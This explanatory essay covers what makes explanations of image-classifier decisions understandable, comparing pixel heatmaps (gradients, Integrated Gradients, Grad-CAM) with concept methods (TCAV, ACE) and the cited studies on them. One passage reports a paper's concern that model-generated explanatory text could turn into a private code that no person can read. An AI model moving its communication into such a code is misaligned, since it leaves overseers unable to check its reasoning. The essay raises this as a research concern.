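# What makes an explanation of an AI decision understandable to a human reader

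## What it means to understand an explanation of a model's decision

An explanation of an AI decision is anything a person can look at or read to learn why a model gave a particular output, or how the model behaves in general. It may be a coloured map laid over a photograph, a short list of features, a sentence, or pages of written reasoning. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that builds such explanations, disagree about what makes one understandable. Some want to show every detail that influenced the output, others want to name a few things the reader already knows, and others build the explanation around the reader's question. The disagreement is easiest to follow with a system whose decisions anyone can check by eye, such as an image classifier.

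An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "wolf", usually with a probability. Its developers collect labelled photographs and run a training procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its labels match those in the collection. The result can be very accurate, but it contains no written rule for recognizing a wolf that someone could read. Training also picks up patterns that go with the right label, even if they have nothing to do with the object in the picture.

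Some medical models have made decisions for worrying reasons. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a hip-fracture detector that relied on the type of scanner used for the X-ray. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) cites a cancer classifier that relied on rulers in the photographs, which dermatologists had put there because they already suspected cancer. That classifier scored well on its benchmark, so the problem could not be detected from its accuracy alone.

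*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) argues that some systems, such as those that sort mail by postal code or serve advertisements, need no explanation, either because errors do little harm or because people already trust the system after long use. It argues that explanations are needed when the formal statement of a task leaves something out. Nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, or write down all that "fair" means in a loan decision, and an explanation is one way to make such gaps visible.

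### The husky and the wolf

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. They chose 20 training pictures so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier labelled the animal a wolf if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and a husky otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose, so it mislabelled a husky in a snowy yard as a wolf.

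A variant of that classifier that also gives a little weight to the shape of the ears might label a husky in the snow "wolf", and its owner might want to know why. One possible answer is a heatmap. A method scores each pixel's contribution to the output, for instance by measuring how the output shifts as the pixel changes, and software overlays the scores on the photograph as colours. Ribeiro and colleagues took their classifier's features from an image network called Inception. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) describes the main version of Inception, which takes pictures of 224 × 224 pixels. A heatmap of that size holds 50,176 scores.

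Another possible answer is the line "mostly snow, a little ear shape". It uses concepts, which are units that people recognise and can usually name. A method must first find these concepts in the model's internal activity. The heatmap and the line explain the same decision, and a reader could reasonably ask for either.

### Intelligibility, faithfulness and plausibility

Intelligibility, or understandability, is how well a given reader can understand an explanation, so it varies between readers. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a machine-learning practitioner may be able to read a small probabilistic network, while a lay person may prefer a few weighted features. Faithfulness, which some studies call correctness or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did. Plausibility is how well an explanation fits what the reader already finds reasonable, and an unfaithful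 explanation can still be highly plausible.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the now standard account of the difference between faithfulness and plausibility. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) applies it to language models, whose fluent explanations can hide their reliance on a spurious correlation.

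An explanation can easily be faithful but unreadable. Suppose all 50,176 scores are correct, and the classifier's owner receives them as a table of numbers. Reading the table at one second per number takes almost fourteen hours, and the owner must still work out which numbers belong to pixels showing snow. Showing the scores as colours helps, because the eye groups neighbouring pixels, but how much it helps has to be tested.

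An explanation written in words can still be opaque to a human reader. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a system in which one component turns a model's internal activity into text and another reconstructs the activity from that text. The paper raises the possibility that the text could become a private code, in which words take on new meanings that the second component decodes perfectly but no person can understand.

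An explanation can also be clear but false. "It has a long muzzle and a grey coat" is easy to understand, and a zoologist might give the same reason, but neither muzzle nor coat affected the snow classifier's output. An owner who believed this explanation would expect the classifier to keep working in summer. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning.

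Faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation shorter than the model must lose something, so Jacovi and Goldberg ask whether it is faithful enough for its purpose. "Mostly snow, a little ear shape" leaves out the light backgrounds that can pass for snow, but it is still enough to warn an owner against using the classifier in July. The degree of faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers use indirect tests instead, and the 2026 thesis on language models calls validating faithfulness an open problem because the results can vary with the task and the model.

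### Does a useful explanation have to be plausible?

In *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, the education researchers Pinto and Paquette (2024) arranged these properties in a hierarchy to reconcile criteria that researchers in machine learning and human-computer interaction had been using under different names. Usefulness is at the top, and it requires an explanation to meet a minimum threshold for both intelligibility and faithfulness. An explanation must be plausible to be intelligible, and it must be stable to be faithful, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations.

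The husky example fits the upper part of this scheme. The table of scores is not intelligible, the sentence about the muzzle is not faithful, and the line about snow is both intelligible and faithful. Pinto and Paquette acknowledge that not everyone thinks faithfulness is necessary. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People who use it make better decisions because the odd highlights alert them to the model's mistakes, but they learn nothing true about how the model works. Someone who wants to know how the model decides therefore needs a faithful explanation, while someone who only wants help with a task may not.

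The plausibility requirement is more doubtful. Pinto and Paquette defend it by arguing that plausibility matters to sense-making. Their example of a nonsensical explanation is that a model rated a student as disengaged because the student did well on a problem. *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors* (Pinto and Paquette, 2025) repeats the requirement and uses the framework to guide the design of a small network that detects students who guess their way through a tutoring program.

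The explanation "it looked at the snow" is easy to understand, even though snow is a poor reason to call an animal a wolf and will surprise an owner who assumed the classification was based on the animal. The owner can immediately predict how the classifier will label the next husky in a snowy yard.

One remark in the 2024 framework is hard to reconcile with the requirement. Pinto and Paquette write that a faithful but implausible explanation is evidence of a fault in the model. That seems right, and finding such faults is the main reason to explain the snow classifier. But a person can use an explanation as evidence only after understanding it, so if implausible explanations were unintelligible, nobody could use them to find a fault.

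Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) reverse this order in a second paper from the same year, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*: the reader first comprehends the steps a model took, then judges whether they are plausible. They also treat the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical problem, because a person who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, while a system built to be plausible is designed to persuade them.

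Ribeiro and colleagues showed their classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students with training in machine learning, first without explanations and then with the parts of each picture that decided the prediction. The number who named snow or the background as a possible basis for the predictions rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. So most of them understood an explanation that gave a bad reason. But the group was small, and nearly half had thought of snow beforehand. Students of machine learning also know that classifiers can rely on backgrounds, so they may have found "snow" a bad reason for the label but a believable account of the model.

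A larger experiment shows that expectations matter. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to judge from explanations whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use. Some of the classifiers relied on a spurious signal, such as a tag or a stripe pattern added to the pictures. Participants who were not warned about such signals failed to detect this reliance with any of the three explanation methods tested. Among those who were warned, only a concept-based method helped, and only when the signal was visible.

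This experiment is weaker support for Pinto and Paquette than it first appears. The viewer of a heatmap has to form the idea that the model used the tag and then find it in the colours, which is hard for someone who does not suspect it. Some of the explanations may also have failed to show the signal. The experiment suggests that expectations help people find a message in an explanation, but it does not show that people cannot understand an unexpected message stated in plain words.

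Part of the disagreement is over what "plausibility" means. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) defines it as whether an explanation is meaningful and makes sense to the user. By that definition, the sentence about snow is plausible and the requirement is almost automatically true. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation methods, uses the more common definition, agreement with human knowledge and expectations, which makes the requirement too strong. The review reports that most authors include plausibility among their criteria for interpretability.

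Many automatic measures score an explanation by how well it agrees with what people consider the right evidence, which *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls "the pitfall of plausibility". A measure that rewards heatmaps for highlighting the animal would give the snow classifier's true heatmap a lower score than a false one.

### Three kinds of evaluation

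Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests of explanations into three kinds. Application-grounded evaluation observes real users doing their real task, such as rangers sorting pictures from trail cameras. Human-grounded evaluation gives people a simplified task, such as predicting the classifier's output for a new photograph. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a computed proxy for quality, often the number of parts in the explanation, instead of human participants. The result means little unless earlier experiments have linked the proxy to human understanding.

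Researchers rarely test explanations with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched titles and abstracts and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They could confirm a human study in 128 of them, or 0.7%. This kind of search misses some studies, but they estimate that even if the true number were ten times higher, the share would be only 7%.

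### Units and their number

An explanation's parts can differ in kind as well as number. Doshi-Velez and Kim list separately the form and the number of an explanation's "cognitive chunks", their term for its basic units. LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced with the husky example, has a separate setting for each. It explains one prediction at a time by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on altered copies of the input. For pictures, its units are patches of adjoining, similar pixels, and a limit K, set to ten in one demonstration, fixes how many patches the reader sees. A reader might recognise a stretch of snow and an ear in ten patches, but would see only dots in ten single pixels.

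Carter and colleagues found that an explanation with few parts can still be hard to understand if people can't interpret the parts. They worked with classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs 32 pixels square, and searched each picture for a minimal set of pixels that could support the classifier's label alone. On average, less than 5% of the picture, about 50 pixels, was enough for 99% confidence. An explanation made of those pixels is short and accurate about the classifier, but the pixels look like meaningless specks to a person.

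An explanation made of familiar units can also fail if it has too many of them. Readers could understand every entry in a list of 300 named concepts and their weights, but few could say afterwards why the model classified the husky as a wolf. Ribeiro and colleagues likewise point out that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, a user may be able to inspect any single weight and still not understand the prediction.

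The heatmap of the husky consists of 50,176 pixels and the line about snow consists of two concepts, so they differ in both the kind and the number of units. If readers do better with the line, the cause may be the familiar units, the small number of them, or both. To find out, an experimenter has to hold one fixed and vary the other.

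## The case for showing every pixel's contribution

One option is to keep all 50,176 pixels instead of using two concepts. On this view, an explanation should report how much each part of the picture contributed to the output and let the reader decide what the parts mean together. Pixel attribution methods take this approach. They all produce a heatmap, but they define "contribution" differently, and a reader who doesn't know the definition can easily misread the colours.

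### Gradients and SmoothGrad

An image classifier computes a score for each label and chooses the label with the highest score. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) begins with a simple classifier that multiplies each pixel's value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network has no such fixed weights, but for very small changes to any one photograph, its score for a label behaves almost like a weighted sum of the pixel values. The weights in that sum are the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes as each pixel changes.

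Software can compute the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network. A colour photograph has three values per pixel, so Simonyan and colleagues took the largest of the three gradients, ignoring their signs. They needed only the trained network and the picture, not object outlines or a list of parts.

Gradient maps tend to look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the picture. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, considered the possibility that the scatter is faithful and that those pixels really are central to the decision. They favoured another explanation. When they changed a photograph by amounts too small for a person to see, the gradient of a single pixel swung sharply, although the network's label stayed correct. One gradient may therefore reflect an accident of the exact pixel values. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the photograph, computes the gradient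 map of the noisy copy, repeats this n times and averages the maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_k)$$

Here M_c(x) is the gradient map of picture x for label c, and each ε_k is a fresh sample of noise. Noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

Smilkov and colleagues had no correct map to compare against, so they inspected maps for 200 pictures and judged them by eye, partly on whether the highlights fell on the object and not on the background. Those judgements measure plausibility, so they are weak evidence that SmoothGrad makes maps more faithful.

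The same paper describes how much the map depends on its colouring. A few pixels usually have gradients far above the rest, and unless the software caps those values, the map may come out almost entirely black.

### Integrated Gradients

A gradient measures sensitivity, which can differ from contribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function with one input whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the function is flat, so the gradient is 0, even though the input alone raised the output. Similarly, if snow in a photo raises a classifier's probability for "wolf" almost to 1, the gradient on the snow pixels could be near zero.

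Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of evidence. For photographs this is usually a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real picture, as if fading the photograph up from black, and averages the gradient along the way. It then multiplies each pixel's average by the distance that the pixel has moved:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

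F is the network's output, x the picture, x′ the baseline, and α the position along the line. Between 20 and 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5%.

The function f = x₁·x₂ shows the difference. With (0, 0) as the baseline, consider the output at (2, 3), which is 6. The gradient for x₁ is x₂, which is 3, and the gradient for x₂ is x₁, which is 2. These gradients measure how a small change in each input affects the output, and their sum, 5, has no particular meaning.

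For Integrated Gradients, the points on the line are (2α, 3α). The gradient for x₁ is 3α, which averages 1.5 along the line. Multiplying this average by the change in x₁, which is 2, gives a score of 3. The gradient for x₂ is 2α, which averages 1, and multiplying by the change in x₂, which is 3, also gives a score of 3. The scores sum to 6, which is the whole output.

This property, completeness, holds in general: the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′). *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness gives meaning to a score's size and sign. A pixel with a score of 0.02 accounts for 0.02 of the output, whereas a gradient of 0.02 can only be compared with other gradients.

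Sundararajan and colleagues argued from axioms such as completeness because they found no experiment that could tell whether a strange-looking attribution map was the fault of the network or of the method. They proved that, among methods that accumulate gradients along a single path, only Integrated Gradients, which uses a straight line, always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that such uniqueness results hold only within a class of methods fixed in advance, so Integrated Gradients still rests on assumptions.

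The scores depend on the choice of baseline. With (1, 1) as the baseline, the scores in the worked example become 2 and 3, which sum to the rise in output from 1 to 6. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero because it is the same as the baseline. The wolf's black nose could therefore never appear on the map, however much it mattered to the decision.

### Grad-CAM and occlusion

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, took their map from inside the network. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of small grids, called feature maps, and each grid records where in the picture some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the label's score for every cell of every grid. It averages these over each grid to get one weight per grid, adds up the weighted grids, and sets negative totals to zero:

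$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Here y^c is the score for label c, A^k is the k-th grid, Z is its number of cells, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In two widely used networks the grids measure 14 × 14, and software stretches the result to the size of the photograph. A Grad-CAM heatmap therefore looks like the output of a pixel method, covering 50,176 pixels, but it contains only 196 numbers. ReLU also removes all evidence against the label.

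Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used occlusion, a method that needs no gradients. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, they slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. They wanted to know whether the network was recognising the object or relying on its surroundings, as in the husky example. For a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face changed the most probable label to "tennis ball". The procedure is easy to explain, but Sundararajan and colleagues note a weakness of such tests. An altered picture may be unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall merely because the picture is odd.

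Applied to f = x₁·x₂ at (2, 3), the methods give these scores:

| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Sum | What a score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | 5 | Effect of a small change |
| SmoothGrad (on average) | 3 | 2 | 5 | The same, averaged over nearby inputs |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 6 | Share of the rise from the baseline |
| Occlusion (one input set to 0) | 6 | 6 | 12 | Loss when the input is missing |

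None of these scores is a mistake. Grad-CAM has no row because it needs a network with internal grids.

### Why keep all the detail?

The best argument for these maps is that nobody has to guess in advance what the model might be using. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search engine. It did well on other pictures from that source but reached only 82% accuracy at test time. Grad-CAM maps showed that it was using faces and hairstyles. The researchers then found that 78% of the doctors in the training pictures were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added pictures of female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%. A method restricted to a list of medical concepts, such as stethoscopes and white coats, could not have identified hairstyle.

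Sundararajan and colleagues report two findings that would have been even harder to anticipate. A network that sorted questions by the type of answer they needed treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a network that predicted the activity of molecules, several atoms received identical scores even though they were bonded to different neighbours, which led the researchers to discover a flaw in the network's design.

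Explaining a decision with a set vocabulary can also lose detail. When Integrated Gradients was applied to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, it gave positive scores to the edges of lesions and negative scores to their interiors. An explanation that used only the word "lesion" would have been correct but would have left out this difference. The same pixel map can also serve both the owner of the snow classifier, who may want to divide a picture into snow and dog, and an engineer, who may be looking for traces of the camera.

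Completeness strengthens the case, because readers can choose their own groups afterwards and add up the scores. In one molecule, Sundararajan and colleagues found that pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of the prediction and all other pairs for −3%. The husky's owner could total the scores on the snow and on the ears, and see how much of the output was left over. The owner could then summarize the map as "mostly snow, a little ear shape", which doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct the map.

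Scores that account for the whole output still don't fully explain the model. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that Integrated Gradients does not address interactions between inputs or the logic of the network. The function g = 1.5x₁ + x₂ has an output of 6 at (2, 3), as does the product in the worked example, and Integrated Gradients again gives 3 and 3. But if x₁ drops to 0, the product falls to 0 while g only falls to 3. So a map of every pixel, like any explanation shorter than the model, leaves something out. Two models can have identical scores for one picture and respond quite differently to the next.

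### Where the evidence is, and what it is

Longo, Brcic and colleagues observe in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) that people often find attributions on images easy to understand. When a horse classifier's map highlights a copyright watermark, it is easy to see that the classifier is using the wrong evidence. But the map shows only where the evidence is. If it highlights the teeth of a 20-year-old the model labelled "young adult", the cue could be the whiteness of the teeth or the smile.

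The husky's heatmap has the same gap, because a bright patch over the snow could mean that the model responds to snow, to anything pale, or to smooth texture. The difference matters to the owner because these possibilities lead to different predictions for a husky on a sandy beach.

A defender of heatmaps can reply that looking at more of them helps, but readers can only test the causes they think of. A few pictures of huskies on sand would show whether the network was responding to snow or to paleness. The doctors and nurses example shows that this approach can work, but the map there only pointed to heads. The researchers identified gender as the problem by looking at the kinds of errors the network made and counting the training pictures. The unwarned participants in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment had difficulty because they did not think of the right cause to test.

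Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*, respond by using shapes as the unit of attribution. Their method first splits the picture at every brightness level and collects the connected dark and bright areas, filling any holes. These shapes are either separate or nested inside one another. The method discards shapes that largely overlap ones it already has, then labels the rest by size, on an eight-step scale, and by geometry: elongated, circle, triangle, rectangle, polygon or complex.

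It then estimates a Shapley value for each shape. This value, which comes from game theory, is the average change in the output when a shape joins the picture, taken over all combinations of the other shapes, with mid-grey in place of the missing ones. In the example f = x₁·x₂, an input adds nothing if it joins first and 6 if it joins second, so each gets 3, as with Integrated Gradients. The two methods can disagree, however. When the output is the smaller of two inputs, at (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley method splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

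The output is a heatmap and a sentence built from a template, such as one saying that a large complex structure and a small circular structure mainly support the prediction. The sentence partly describes the evidence, but the owner of the snow classifier would learn only that a large complex structure mattered. The labels can also be wrong. On photographs of German traffic signs, whose shapes are fixed by law, the method found and correctly named the sign's shape about 74% of the time.

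Prabhakaran and colleagues tested the heatmaps on 43 people. Each person saw a heatmap beside a copy of the picture that showed only the most important region, and chose the object's name from four options or answered "not sure". The visible area was the same size for every method. Participants were right 91.7% of the time with Grad-CAM, 89.7% with MorphoSHAP, 85.6% with SHAP-BPT and 81.6% with PartitionSHAP. The last two compute Shapley values for different kinds of region from those MorphoSHAP uses. Differences in decision time were not statistically significant. Participants then saw the full picture, its label and all four heatmaps, and picked the one or two that gave the clearest and most accurate explanation. They chose MorphoSHAP in 60.1% of trials, SHAP-BPT in 24.6% and Grad-CAM in 15.2%.

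These results suggest that people like looking at regions, but they are weaker evidence that people understood the model. People can easily name an object from a fragment that shows it, whatever the network used. A faithful mask for the snow classifier would show a patch of snow, and hardly anyone would answer "wolf". The tasks also used heatmaps and masks without the sentences, so they did not test the shape vocabulary, which is the method's main way of describing what the evidence is. Grad-CAM gave the highest accuracy, although participants chose it least often of these three methods.

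### Cues that people cannot see

Leaving abstraction to the reader assumes that the reader can see what the model has picked up. *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations* (Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars, 2021) describes a case where the reader can't. The researchers trained a network to tell photographs of real faces from computer-generated ones, and it was right 99.97% of the time. Its heatmaps covered almost the whole face, and a viewer could learn nothing from them. The network was using high spatial frequencies, meaning very fine variation in brightness from one pixel to the next, which the human eye barely registers. When the researchers blurred away this variation but kept the edges, the network's accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance.

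A controlled experiment showed that a network may rely on a faint cue even when a clearly visible one is available. The researchers marked one class of face pictures with both a small white square and a faint darkening of pixel rows. Either mark was enough to identify the class, but the network's heatmaps did not highlight the square at all. After filtering weakened the row pattern, a newly trained network's heatmaps highlighted the square instead.

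In a further test, Wang and colleagues deleted the 20% of pixels that the map ranked highest, and the network's accuracy stayed at around 99%. Deleting the same number of pixels at random reduced it to chance, because random deletions disturb the fine pattern all over the picture, while the top-ranked pixels sit together in a few places. This result counts against a defence that supporters of pixel maps could offer, which is that a heatmap covering the whole face accurately reports a cue that is everywhere, and that a list of concepts would have no word for it either. A spatial frequency is a relation between neighbouring pixels, so a separate score for each pixel may be the wrong way to report it. MorphoSHAP would not help, since Prabhakaran and colleagues say it may work less well when predictions depend on fine texture.

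Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should steer networks during training towards features that people can perceive. A second network, which they trained on filtered faces, reached 98.57%, and its heatmaps highlighted faults such as odd teeth and mismatched earrings. Of 84 people who compared heatmaps from the two networks, 69 more often chose the second network's as closer to their own idea of why a face was fake. This comparison measures plausibility. About 73% of participants also felt they had become better at spotting fakes, but the study did not check whether they had.

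The proposal is reasonable where a developer is free to retrain and can accept a small loss of accuracy. But it replaces the model instead of explaining it, so a clear map of the new network doesn't help someone who has to account for a decision the original network already made.

### Which question does a heatmap answer?

People usually present a heatmap without saying what it compares. Selvaraju and colleagues noticed that some fine-grained maps of a photograph with a cat and a dog look nearly the same whether they explain "cat" or "dog". They showed 43 online workers maps of two-object pictures and asked which object each map depicted. The workers were right 44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, and 61% of the time when it was combined with Grad-CAM.

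*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible questions along two axes. The reference frame is either pointwise ("Why husky?") or contrastive ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"). The granularity is either a single class, such as husky, or a group, such as dog. A map that highlights fur texture may be a good answer to "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" but a poor one to "Why dog and not cat?"

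Suppose snow adds 4 points to a classifier's score for "wolf" and nothing to its score for "husky", while a grey coat adds 3 points to both. A pointwise map for "wolf" highlights the snow and the coat. A contrastive map for "wolf and not husky" subtracts the husky contributions from the wolf contributions and highlights only the snow. Both maps are faithful, but a reader who mistakes the pointwise map for the contrastive one will wrongly conclude that the coat helped decide between the two animals.

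This reply keeps the pixel map and adds the question. To check whether maps fit their questions, Elisha and colleagues devised four measures. Each one blacks out the highest-scoring pixels in steps, from 10% to 90% of the picture, and tracks the probabilities the question is about, such as the gap between two classes or the average over a group. Of the ten methods they tested, Iterated Integrated Attributions, which three of the four researchers had helped develop, scored highest throughout. Integrated Gradients came last of the five methods tested on convolutional networks, despite satisfying completeness. Elisha and colleagues attribute this to its scattered maps. None of the four measures involves a reader, so they don't show whether the husky's owner would draw the right conclusion with the question printed beside the map.

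## The case for naming a few concepts

The owner of the snow classifier may want to know whether snow mattered, which is a simpler question than the one a heatmap answers. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) argues that people really want to ask questions of this kind, such as whether "glass" or "paper" mattered more to a prediction, and that scores for single pixels do not connect to such ideas. Concept explanations start with a named concept and measure its effect on the output.

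A trained network represents a picture as activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes, and has no labelled place where it stores "snow". *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) treats explanation as translating those numbers into concepts that people hold.

### Concept vectors and the TCAV score

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV, lets the user define a concept by example. To define snow, for example, the user collects photographs of snow and a second set of random photographs. Software runs both sets through the network and records the activations in one chosen layer. It then trains a linear classifier, which separates two groups of points with a flat boundary, to tell the sets apart. The concept vector is the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the snow pictures.

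Real layers hold thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the snow pictures have average activations of (3, 1) and the random pictures (1, 1). Subtracting the random average from the snow average, a simpler substitute for the linear classifier, gives a concept vector of (2, 0). In this layer, only the first number distinguishes snow pictures from the others.

The next step is to find out whether moving in the snow direction changes the score for "wolf". The software computes the gradient of that score, as the pixel methods do, but with respect to the activations instead of the pixels. Suppose that for one photograph the gradient is (0.5, −1). The sensitivity to snow is the product of the gradient and the concept vector:

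$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v = (0.5 \times 2) + (-1 \times 0) = +1$$

In this formula, f(x) is the activations of picture x, h is the function that computes the label's score from them, and v is the concept vector. The result is positive, so making the activations slightly more snow-like raises the score for "wolf". Kim and colleagues first scale the vector to length 1, which would make the sensitivity 0.5 but leave its sign unchanged.

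The TCAV score is the share of a class's pictures for which the sensitivity is positive. If the sensitivity is positive for 8 of 10 wolf pictures, the score is 0.8.

The score doesn't measure the size of the effect. A concept that raises the output slightly in every picture scores 1, while one that raises it a lot in six pictures out of ten scores only 0.6. The score also describes a whole class, so an owner who asks about one husky needs the sensitivity for that photograph. The sensitivity is a gradient, so, like a gradient map, it can miss a concept once the output has levelled off.

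Any collection of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with fresh random pictures, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer of a widely used network, "striped" passed this test for zebras, but "dotted" failed despite a high score.

The researchers also tested TCAV in a case where they could work out what each network relied on. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, which in some training sets was often wrong. They then removed the captions, and networks that had relied on them lost accuracy. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty online workers then looked at heatmaps from the same networks and rated how important the picture and the caption had been. Their ratings were right 52% of the time,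 when guessing would give 50%, and they were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

This comparison favours TCAV more than it should. The researchers read the TCAV scores themselves, whereas the workers had to interpret heatmaps. Nobody tested whether workers who saw the scores would have understood the networks better.

### Units people already use

People already reason in concepts when they make the decisions that these models imitate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) gives the example of radiologists, who grade knee arthritis by looking for signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. An explanation in those terms fits the way a radiologist already reasons, and she can compare it with her own reading of the X-ray.

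People can also share concepts in conversation. The owner of the classifier can tell a colleague over the phone that it relies on snow, but would have to send the heatmap. Kim and colleagues give an example of how a shared vocabulary can help, from a network that grades diabetic eye disease. TCAV showed that one kind of aneurysm counted towards the "mild" grade, although doctors associate it with a more severe one. The network also often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor advising the researchers said she would like to tell the model to give that kind of aneurysm less weight for mild cases. She could be this specific because the explanation used a term from her own work.

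Third, a concept can apply to many pictures, while a heatmap describes only one. Kim and colleagues point out that if a cat's ears are brighter on one map than on another, the viewer still doesn't know how much ears matter to the label "cat". The word "snow" applies to photographs the owner has not seen yet, so it helps the owner predict how the model will label the next husky in a snowy yard.

Concept vectors can also help determine whether the bright patch means snow, pale colours or smooth texture. The owner can train the linear classifier to separate pictures of snow from pictures of sand, rather than from random pictures, but has to think of sand first. Kim and colleagues call the result a relative concept vector and recommend it for related concepts, such as brown and black hair. If moving towards snow and away from sand raises the score for "wolf", paleness alone is not the cause.

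### Finding concepts without a list

In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues object that TCAV can only test concepts that someone has chosen and illustrated. There are unlimited possible concepts, and people may choose the wrong ones. Their method, ACE, extracts candidate concepts from the pictures.

"Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations" sets out three requirements that a concept must meet for people to understand the explanation. First, the concept must be meaningful, so an example of it should mean something on its own, and different people should give it a similar meaning. A patch of fur can meet this requirement, but a single pixel may not. Second, the concept must be coherent, with examples that look alike and differ from examples of other concepts. Third, it must be important, which means that it is necessary for predicting the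 class correctly.

Meaningfulness and coherency concern the reader, while importance concerns the model. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate importance by saying that the object in a picture is necessary and the colour of the background is not. That is true of a classifier that works as intended, but the background was decisive for the snow classifier. Importance therefore has to be measured on the model, not assumed from what ought to matter, and ACE measures it using TCAV.

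ACE starts with pictures of one class, 50 in the main experiment. It divides each picture into patches three times, at resolutions of 15, 50 and 80 patches, to capture whole objects, their parts and their textures. It resizes every patch to the network's input size and records the activations. It groups patches with similar activations into clusters and discards patches far from their cluster's centre. Each cluster is a candidate concept, and ACE ranks the concepts by their TCAV scores.

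Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 classes and showed some of the results to 30 people. Participants correctly picked the odd one out of six patches 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for hand-labelled concepts. They also chose a set of patches showing a concept as more meaningful than a set of random patches from the same class 95.6% of the time. When they described the concept in one word, an average of 56% used the most common word or a synonym.

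These results support coherency more strongly than meaningfulness. People could see that the patches belonged together, but nearly half used a different word from the majority. ACE returns patches without names, so readers must name the concepts themselves. Two readers may therefore come away with different explanations, and the names they choose may be wrong.

ACE can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. The most important concept it found for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball, and 48 of the 50 training pictures that the researchers inspected contained a jersey. Supporters of pixel maps cite this kind of discovery as a reason to keep all the detail.

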